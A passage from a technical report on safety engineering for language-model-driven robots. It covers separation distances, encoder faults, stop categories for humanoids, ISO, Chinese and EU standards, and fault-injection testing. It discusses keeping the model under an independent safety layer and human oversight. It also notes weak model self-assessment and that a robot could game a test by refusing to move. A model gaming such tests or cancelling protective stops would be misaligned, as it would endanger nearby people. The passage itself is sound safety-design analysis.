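ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes this material, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas are in its binding Annex L. The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. The definitions of the last three terms come from *Safe physical HRI* (2019).

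| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
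| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | Depends on the robot |

The first three terms add up to about 0.77 m, most of which comes from the person's walking. A slow reaction therefore adds a lot of distance even if the robot barely moves. If the stop had to wait 0.4 seconds for the next image to reach a VLA model, the reaction time would be 0.5 seconds and the distance would grow to about 1.6 m, which is a good reason to keep the model out of the stopping circuit.

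Designers tend to treat the last term, the robot's position uncertainty, as negligible. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a typical value of 0.1 mm. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) uses 0.05 mm for the UR10e, a common arm. That is also the arm's published repeatability, which is only how closely it returns to the same place, so an arm with a mis-set encoder can have the same repeatability while returning to the wrong place.

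The mis-set shoulder encoder put the hand 2 cm from its reported position, which is 200 times the typical allowance. But 2 cm is less than 3% of 0.77 m, so this error alone would rarely affect whether the robot stops in time.

A frozen reading is much worse, because the error has no upper limit. If the only encoder comes loose while the robot's hand approaches a person at 0.5 m/s, the reported position falls behind the real one by half a metre every second. The software also calculates the robot's speed as zero, so Sr and Ss fall to zero and the required distance shrinks as the hand gets closer to the person.

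According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, designers must account for hardware faults and worst-case delays when setting the uncertainty terms. With the two encoders described above, the allowance would have to cover any disagreement between them that is too small to trigger a stop. A tolerance of 0.01 radians allows 8 mm of error at the hand, 80 times the typical figure.

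Distance monitoring cannot protect someone taking a cup from the robot, because the person and the robot must come within reach of each other. For such tasks the standards allow power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person as long as force and pressure stay within set limits. Umbreit distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. A small position error matters much more here, since an arm that meets a hand 2 cm early can keep pressing on it.

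### Why cutting the power makes a balancing robot fall

A fixed arm can usually stop safely without power, because brakes hold its joints. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. These categories are unrelated to the structural categories of ISO 13849-1.

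A two-legged robot has to keep correcting its posture to stay upright. Suppose its ankles lose power while its mass is 0.7 m above them. A lean of 1 degree will grow to about 21 degrees within a second, even if the other joints lock, and the robot will collapse sooner if they go limp. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap, because the usual safety rules assume that a machine without power is harmless.

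The Siemens team built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of the process of stopping the robot existing standards could cover. A light curtain, an array of beams across the open side of the cell, detects anyone who enters. A safety controller then sends a stop command by radio, and the robot's own software halts it in a balanced stance.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite an ordinary emergency stop that reaches level e. Its sensing, decision and power-cutting parts together have about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, engineers could calculate similar rates for the first two parts but not for the third, because nobody has established how often the balance software fails.

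In the tests reported so far, the team broke the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

The stopping time also adds a lot to the separation distance. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but that total appears to assume a normal radio delay. With the longest delay the system allows, their figures add up to about 1.27 seconds, which is closer to the slowest trial. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, before any allowance for the robot's own motion, and the whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 m.

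A sudden halt can knock the robot over, so braking harder isn't a simple remedy. If a stop command arrives when one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

An arm with a faulty encoder can still stop by cutting its power, but a walking robot that has misjudged which foot is on the ground needs that same faulty body-state estimate to stop without falling. A second sensor channel can reveal the error by disagreeing with the first, but cutting the walking robot's power would still be unsafe.

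Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to a category 1 stop. If the robot needs power to stay standing, category 2 seems a better fit.

### A robot that lowers itself

Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, had already changed how its Digit robot stops. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, from heise online, describes a category 1 stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling. The company acknowledges in *Built for the Real World* that this was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so its deployed humanoids work behind physical barriers.

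Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the robot continuously looks for people and can move away, stop or sit down. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

Kneeling makes mechanical sense, although the headline treats it as fear. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, and if the posture is stable without power, the robot can then switch off its motors like an ordinary machine. Getting into that posture is difficult because lowering the body takes time and needs working balance control throughout. The robot also has to detect the person early enough. A promotional video cannot show how often the manoeuvre fails, or whether it works when a joint reading is wrong.

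### Standards for robots that balance

Agility also helped propose a new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The ISO proposal explains why no existing standard fully covers balancing robots in factories. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

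The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text. National standards bodies must vote on a later draft before ISO can publish it. A second part will cover how companies install these robots.

The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. It would not have applied to the humanoids that kicked children at public shows.

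ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots used outside industry. The 2014 edition covers personal-care robots, including mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements and machines that carry people. ISO has since drafted a revision that covers service robots more generally. ISO 13482 fits a household humanoid better than ISO 10218-1, which excludes consumer products and service robots that interact with the public.

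Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They also require the robot to update its proprioceptive (body-state) data at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds.

These requirements limit delay but not error. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels only 2.5 mm between updates, so its position data will be recent, but an encoder with a shifted zero can supply 200 wrong angles a second and still comply. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, describes the figures as a minimum and believes a robot with slower updates would barely be able to move.

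More rules are likely to follow. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan to produce these standards by 2028, including some on safety governance. Public comment on the plan closed on 23 September 2026.

### What the rules ask of the language model

None of these standards is known to set requirements specifically for language models. The official contents list of ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) includes safety clauses on topics such as fault detection, stopping and speed monitoring, and none of its titles mentions artificial intelligence. This follows from how functional safety works, since the standard does not need to cover the program commanding the robot if the speed limit and protective stop work whatever that program commands.

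Two standards come closer to covering a language model's errors. The Chinese standard on decision-making and planning requires robots to extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy, which allows up to one error in 20. This requirement would apply to a language model doing that work. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 has a clause on harm from a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions. A language model's planning mistakes would presumably count, although the clause predates today's models.

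The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the current Machinery Directive. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in.

The monitor that Jadhav and colleagues update after every run would probably count if a manufacturer used it to trigger protective stops. It is less clear whether a network that stops changing after training would count, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving".

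The regulation also restricts control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, even if they perform no safety function. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A language-model planner could fall under this rule, again depending on what "self-evolving" means. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and those records must remain available for a year.

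A language model can also become part of a safety function by accident. If an integrator lets a planner's reports of successful grasps change the robot's payload settings, which ISO 10218-1 covers, the collision stop depends on those reports being correct. Testing alone could hardly show that the planner meets performance level d, because it would take about three million hours without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million hours.

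## What self-monitoring should be required before a robot works near people

Nobody could realistically test a language model for long enough to trust it with a safety function, so regulators have to decide whether and how it should help monitor the robot's body. Engineers and researchers have defended four approaches: leaving safety to a separate certified layer, making the model detect its own failures, building robots too slow and weak to do much harm, or keeping a person in charge.

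### Leaving safety to a separate layer

The usual design for runtime monitoring is the Simplex architecture. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a learned controller operates the system while a monitor checks safety conditions. If a condition fails, a simpler, verified controller takes over. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this separation of capability from assurance a defining feature of robot safety. The head of the company STATE16, Or, argues that the final authority over physical action should include constraints that lie outside the model and that people can inspect.

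A manufacturer may replace the language model every few months, but evidence that such a layer keeps the arm from exceeding 250 millimetres a second stays valid as long as nobody alters the layer or the arm. The layer also covers errors that nobody anticipated, because it works regardless of why the model issued a bad command. None of these works claims that a model's self-knowledge is worthless, but if the layer stopped every dangerous motion, self-knowledge would affect only how useful the robot is.

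One objection is that the safety layer also needs an accurate estimate of the body's state. As Or points out, a low-level controller may accept a dangerous command because it treats out-of-date information as valid. Defenders can reply that the layer should have its own sensors, such as a second encoder on each joint. That works for arms but not yet for humanoids, because existing methods let Ding and colleagues assess the chain only as far as the robot's balance software.

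The harder objection is that the layer has no information about the task. If a planner wrongly believes the robot has put down a knife, the robot can turn towards a child with the knife still in its gripper while every joint stays within its limits. A simple rule could help, such as slowing the arm until a sensor shows that the gripper is empty. But the same rule would slow a robot carrying a sponge, and no list of rules will cover every object in a home. The layer should decide when the robot stops, but it cannot decide what the robot should do next.

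A safety layer that intervenes too often makes the robot less useful. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes identifying, before deployment, the situations in which a learned policy provably obeys the safety rules. The layer then needs to intervene only in other situations. But a wrong estimate of a joint angle could make the robot appear to be in a proven situation when it is not, and the layer might then not intervene when it should.

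### Making the model detect its own failures

Yang and colleagues consider accurate self-assessment fundamental to trustworthy collaboration between people and robots. The best argument for their view is that danger often depends on the task. An empty hand is expected after a handover but dangerous halfway through carrying a pan of hot oil, even though the joint readings may be identical. Only a program that has information about the task can tell the two cases apart.

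*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also argues that physical limits are not enough. It places them last, after one layer that checks the user's intent and another that checks whether the setting permits the action. In its example, rearranged furniture blocks a delivery point, and the physical layer reports the problem upward with a new obstacle map. A program above the physical layer then has to interpret the problem, but that program doesn't have to be the language model.

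The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. They seem to use clear evidence of failure fairly well but to be much worse at finding it. In the household tests by Yang and colleagues, a model's stated confidence was only a weak to moderate guide to whether it had judged its last action correctly, though the simulator sent no error message when it disturbed an action. When the simulator did return an error for another reason, such as an unreachable destination, all eight models generally became less confident of finishing the task. The models changed only one forecast in eight, but the changes tended to help, raising accuracy by an average of 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model.

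The model can also be too slow to catch a fault. If it gets a new image every 0.4 seconds, it may receive no evidence of a fault until a hand moving at 0.5 m/s has travelled 20 cm. It is reasonable to use the model to choose the robot's next step and not for fast reactions, but then another system has to respond to faults during the first half-second.

### Limiting speed, force and mass

Low speed limits reduce harm even if no program detects an error in the robot's body-state estimate. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s but about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s. Power and force limiting in ISO's robot standards is based on similar reasoning.

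ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), a manual from a large maker of industrial robots, shows how this works in practice. On some arms built to work beside people, software estimates the force on the tool from joint torques or motor currents and stops the arm above a set limit. ABB lists several weaknesses:

- The tool must never move faster than 250 millimetres a second while this function protects people.
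- The calculation assumes that the force acts at one point on the tool. If a large tool pinches somebody elsewhere, the true force may be much higher than the estimate.
- The force keeps rising while the arm stops. If an arm moving at 0.25 m/s brakes over 0.1 seconds, it travels another 1.25 cm. At a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, that could add up to 125 newtons.
- A related ABB function, which calculates suitable speeds and forces for contact with people, does not cover contact areas under one square centimetre. That rules out the tip of a knife.

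A software limit also fails if a loose encoder reads zero speed. The best safeguard is to use motors too weak to cause serious injury whatever the software does, although a robot with such motors cannot lift much.

Humanoids can also fall, a danger that a speed limit cannot remove. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, more than 500 times the energy of the slow arm. Low limits are therefore the best protection against undetected errors in a light, fixed arm, but they offer much weaker protection when a heavy robot has to balance.

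### Keeping a person in charge

A person can understand both the task and the danger, and take responsibility for the decision. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed in which a robot's assessment of its own ability, given before a task, helped operators decide whether to take over. Yang and colleagues would have the robot call for help when its corrected confidence is low, but would not show operators its uncorrected confidence, because it could make them trust the robot too much.

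People are slow, however, and their attention drifts. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, too late to prevent the dragging. An arm moving at just 0.25 m/s would travel 1.25 m in that time. People also tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which is called automation complacency. US investigators, whom Or also cites, listed inadequate measures against it among the factors contributing to a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The person nearby may also have no training. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a set of slides from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather criticises existing standards for overlooking untrained users.

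The robot should stop before it asks, so that a slow answer causes a delay rather than an injury. This works well for a fixed arm, unless the arm stops while pressing on somebody. The robot must also ask at the right times, and the act-or-ask threshold shows that this depends on accuracy measured in advance, not on the model's stated confidence.

People are better suited to restarting a robot than to triggering an emergency stop, because a delayed restart does little harm. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, the robot may not move again until someone has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop. By the same reasoning, a language model should not be able to cancel a protective stop.

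The four answers are partly compatible because they apply at different times. Limits on force and speed matter at the moment of contact. A safety layer can stop an arm within a few tenths of a second, a language model needs at least one new image before it can respond, and a person needs several seconds. The remaining dispute is whether the model's part should be compulsory. The evidence supports testing how a model responds to a fault, but it doesn't yet justify relaxing any other protection when a model does well on such a test.

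### Six candidate requirements

Some of these requirements already exist in products or law, but other robot makers do not have to include a feature just because one company does.

| Requirement | Already in products or law | Proposed or tested by researchers | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up check against a known pose | Some industrial arms | | A finer tolerance and a reference outside the joints |
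| Comparison of command and motion | Some industrial arms | Estimates of each joint's remaining ability | A second comparison using a camera |
| Health signals the model can read | | Force data as text, in experiments | Making such signals compulsory |
| No report of success without evidence | A payload check on one type of arm | Software that checks every task condition | An "unconfirmed" status that blocks risky next steps |
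| Fallback suited to posture | Stop categories for machines | Software that chooses between stopping upright and falling | Rules for a robot already touching a person |
| Logs for investigators | EU rules for software that performs safety functions | A standard record for each decision | Raw readings stored beside the estimate |

### A start-up check against a known pose

A constant encoder offset may never produce a residual while the robot works, so it is best to check for one before work starts. In ABB's hardware version of this check, the arm moves to a stored position and presses a physical switch. The safety controller then calculates the arm's position from its motor readings and compares it with the stored one. Until a check succeeds, the arm can move only under manual control at reduced speed. Beckhoff's *Calling a mastering test* describes a similar routine for KUKA arms, in which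 software compares the joint values at a reference position with saved values.

ABB's check accepts any error of up to half a motor turn. With a 100:1 gearbox, that is 1.8 degrees, or 0.031 radians, at the joint. The mis-set shoulder encoder was off by 0.025 radians, so it would pass. The tolerance is suitable for detecting miscounted motor turns, but it would allow a hand 0.8 m from the shoulder to be off by 2.5 cm.

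A robot that works within reach of people needs a precise check of its joint readings. A camera that locates a marker on the hand to within 5 mm could detect a shoulder error of about 0.006 radians when the hand is about 0.8 m from the shoulder. The robot should repeat the check in a second pose, because errors in several joints can cancel out in the first. The reference position also has to be measured independently of the joint encoders, since an arm that uses a faulty encoder to find the pose will seem to be in the right place even when it isn't.

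The startup check would need some floor space and would probably take less than a minute. It would miss an encoder that comes loose an hour later, so a robot that runs all day should repeat the check at regular intervals and after collisions and repairs.

### A comparison of command and motion outside the model

ABB's safety controller continuously compares each motor's target position with its measured position and brings the arm to a controlled stop if they differ too much. This guards against joints that stick or lag, and an estimate like *CAPABLE*'s could detect milder faults.

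The main drawback is false alarms during contact. A robot that polishes or presses parts together often lags behind its target, so ABB lets integrators relax the comparison for such work but forbids people from entering the robot's working space while the relaxed setting is active. A household robot that wipes tables and hands people cups could not follow that rule, because it would need to make contact with objects while people are nearby.

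The comparison would also miss faults that arise before the command reaches the motors. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, a calibration error rotated the model's commands. A motor that perfectly follows a rotated command shows no difference between target and motion. Catching this error requires a second comparison, between the direction the model originally commanded and the direction of the hand's movement in camera images.

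If these checks disagree, the robot can sometimes keep moving under a rule that permits a motion only if it is safe for every body state consistent with the evidence. Suppose the hand appears to be 10 cm from the edge of a forbidden area. With an uncertainty of 2 cm, the robot may move the hand up to 8 cm towards the edge. If a camera and an encoder disagree by 12 cm about the hand's position, the robot may not move it towards the edge at all. This rule makes the robot more cautious as its estimate gets worse, but it depends on a realistic figure for the uncertainty.

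### Health signals in a form the model can read

No known standard requires a robot to report body faults to its language model, and Cui and colleagues gave their models no fault information. Several results suggest that this information would help. Explicit errors made the household planners less confident, and a summary of force data helped most of Pathak and Krishna's models diagnose failed grasps.

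A signal that gives a measurement and its context lets a planner consider more than one cause. The message "wheel speed sensor failed" would have repeated the wrong diagnosis made by Cruise's taxi. A better message would have been "One front wheel has turned faster than the others since a collision four seconds ago. Cause unknown." For an arm, the message might be "The camera places the hand 2 cm from where the joints place it. Grasp unconfirmed."

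Testing the messages takes more work than writing them. If most alarms are false, as base rates suggest they will be, a model may learn to ignore them or ask for help constantly. A VLA model trained only on instructions such as "pick up the cup" may not respond to a sentence about encoders. Engineers would have to include such messages in training and check that they change the robot's behaviour. The messages would also miss any fault that no sensor detects, so they can't replace an automatic stop.

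### No report of success without external evidence

The software checks that Yang and colleagues recommend for every task condition would meet this requirement. *Physical AI*, the survey by Gao and colleagues, illustrates the need for such checks with a robot that washes a cup. The robot can make the right washing motions and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable test.

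One ABB arm already applies this principle to payloads. After the program selects a new payload, the arm makes a short straight movement while the safety controller compares the measured joint torques with those the payload should produce. The arm cannot run automatically until a payload has passed this check. In ABB's example, the arm moves 60 mm at 100 mm/s, so the check takes only about 0.6 seconds, and it avoids the false readings that a wrong payload causes.

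However, the check works only in marked zones, so ABB tells integrators to make sure the robot cannot accidentally drop its load elsewhere. An outside force during the movement can also produce a wrong result. Integrators can enter only eight different payloads, but a kitchen contains far more objects than that, and some, like a paper cup, are too light to detect from the torques.

A sensible requirement for general-purpose robots would have them mark each result as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed. After an unconfirmed result, the planner could continue with harmless steps, but it could not swing the robot's arm past a person on the assumption that the hand was empty. Robots would be slower and would sometimes ask people to confirm the obvious. They would still make mistakes when the evidence is wrong, for instance when a reflection looks like a cup on camera.

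### A fallback suited to the robot's posture

To stop, ABB's robot arms first brake under control. The safety controller cuts the power if they slow down too gradually, or after one second in any case. A walking robot can't use this last resort because it would fall. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that standards lag behind the technology. ISO's revised standard for service robots has now reached the approval stage.

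Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) proposed letting software choose the fallback. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, they trained one program to stop a Unitree G1 upright and two others to assess whether it can. One estimates the chance of a successful stop, and the other estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts an upright stop only if both give favourable results for several consecutive readings. Otherwise it puts its joints into a damping mode, in which they resist motion as it goes down.

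In simulation, the stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human movements. The combined judges wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of their approvals were correct. If both figures come from the same starting states, the judges approved only about 65% of the stops that would have worked. In roughly the other third, the robot would have gone to the ground unnecessarily, which is a poor choice when someone is standing beside it.

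*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a stable stance with both feet on the ground, so the robot can act before it enters a state from which it cannot stop. This should reduce the number of hard choices, but it should also make the robot walk more slowly and cautiously.

Both methods depend on the body-state estimate. Long and colleagues' programs use joint angles, joint speeds and inertial readings, so a faulty encoder could affect both the decision to stop and the stop itself. Neither method addresses contact with a person, who could stay trapped if the robot locks its joints. A fallback should therefore depend on contact as well as posture and let a trapped person push the arm away.

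### Logs kept for investigators

Nobody can tell whether the kicks and falls on video began with a wrong estimate of the robot's body state, mainly for lack of recorded data. The record proposed by Or would include, for each decision, the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the active limits, the other evidence, the decision and the fallback. The EU's rule on recording safety decisions may not cover a planner that performs no safety function.

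For body-state errors, the log should also keep the raw sensor readings, the final estimate, the text the language model received, and all software versions. Ding and colleagues plan to use one shared clock for the controller's records and high-speed video. A clock error of half a second could otherwise reverse the apparent order of a fault and a command.

Joint data takes little storage. Recording the target, measured angle and torque of 29 joints 1,000 times a second, at four bytes per number, produces about 1.25 gigabytes an hour. A robot could keep the last ten minutes in about 210 megabytes and save them permanently after any stop, fall or collision. Camera images need more space and raise privacy problems in homes. Cruise's first public accounts are also a reason to give an outside investigator access, so that the company is not the only one that can examine the data.

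A log does not prevent accidents by itself, and if both encoders share the same offset, it will contain two matching wrong angles. It can still show that those angles conflicted with the camera or the motor current, even if no program checked for the conflict at the time.

### A fault-injection test

These requirements need a test that measures danger to people as well as task success. One possible design combines eight faults with three postures and three distances.

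| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Fault | A constant shoulder offset of 0.025 radians; a slowly drifting encoder; a frozen encoder; a joint that produces 60% of each commanded motion; a delay of 0.3 seconds; an unrecorded 2.4 kg load; a false foot contact; a gripper reported empty while it holds an object |
| Posture of a humanoid | Standing on both feet; in the middle of a step; leaning on a table with one hand |
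| Distance to a person | 2 m; 0.5 m; touching |

That makes 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Tests of a fixed arm would omit the foot-contact fault and use three different postures (folded, extended and pressing on a surface). A dummy with force sensors replaces the person.

The score would come from three measurements. Detection time runs from the start of the fault until the robot begins a protective response. Motion after the fault is the farthest any part of the robot travels before the robot is still, including in a fall. Contact force should include both the peak force and the force that remains after the robot stops, since the remaining force keeps a hand trapped. External cameras and the dummy's sensors have to supply the last two measurements, because the robot's own sensors may be faulty.

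Suppose an encoder freezes while a hand moves at 0.5 m/s. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and braking takes 0.3 seconds, the hand travels 5 cm before braking and 7.5 cm during it. It would stop before reaching a stationary dummy 0.5 m away but would hit one 10 cm away. Detecting the fault 0.1 seconds sooner saves only 5 cm, so at very close range the contact force matters more. A constant offset is present from the moment the robot is switched on, so the start-up check should ideally detect it before the robot approaches anyone.

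The test also needs runs without faults, or a robot could pass by refusing to move. For scoring monitors, Or suggests counting how often they block valid actions, and crediting them for stopping a bad action only if they act while it can still be prevented. Reports should give the result for the worst combination of test conditions as well as the average, because a good average can hide a robot that always falls when a fault occurs mid-step.

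Engineers should test every combination twice, once with health signals going to the language model and once without. If the robot moves less or makes contact with less force when the model receives the signals, there is a much stronger case for making the model part of self-monitoring. If the results are the same, the separate layer is providing all the protection.

### How many trials without a failure

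A robot that passes every trial may still fail occasionally. If it fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n trials produce no failures, the largest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

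Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials for each scenario in their humanoid cell. That is enough for a useful estimate of typical stopping times, but 30 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If engineers spread 300 trials evenly over the 72 combinations, each gets about four. Four successes in one combination are compatible with a failure rate of 53%. Running 300 in each would require 21,600 trials, or 720 hours at two minutes per trial. Running 3,000 in each would take 300 days of continuous testing.

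The limit should be lower for faults that occur more often. If an encoder fails once in 10,000 hours and the robot mishandles one failure in 100, there will be one dangerous event per million hours. Mishandling one in 1,000 reduces that to one per ten million hours. These two rates are the ends of the range for performance level d, although this calculation would not be enough for certification. The calculation suggests that 300 trials are a reasonable minimum for a rare fault, and that a common one needs many more.

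### What simulation can replace

Engineers can do most of the search for dangerous combinations in simulation. Long and colleagues gave 59 simulated motions a difficulty score and tried to stop each one ten times near its most dangerous moment. Motions that scored 0.6 or less failed in 9 of 510 trials, while those above 1.0 failed in all 30. The team then ran five motions, from easy to hard, on a real G1. Engineers could test faults in a similar way by simulating all 72 combinations thousands of times, then testing the worst ones and a random sample of the rest on the real robot.

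Engineers can also use a simulator to test faults that would destroy the hardware, and they can repeat every test whenever the manufacturer updates the language model. But when the trials are simulated, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. A million simulated stops without a failure are weak evidence that the robot will stop on a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't reproduce the sensor noise and continuous motion of a real robot.

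Engineers still need physical trials to test contact force, stopping distance, falls and the behaviour of damaged sensors. If the real robot fails more often than the simulation predicted, they should not rely on the simulated failure rates until they know why. They should also repeat the physical trials after any change to the motors, sensors or balance software, because each of these can change how the robot stops.
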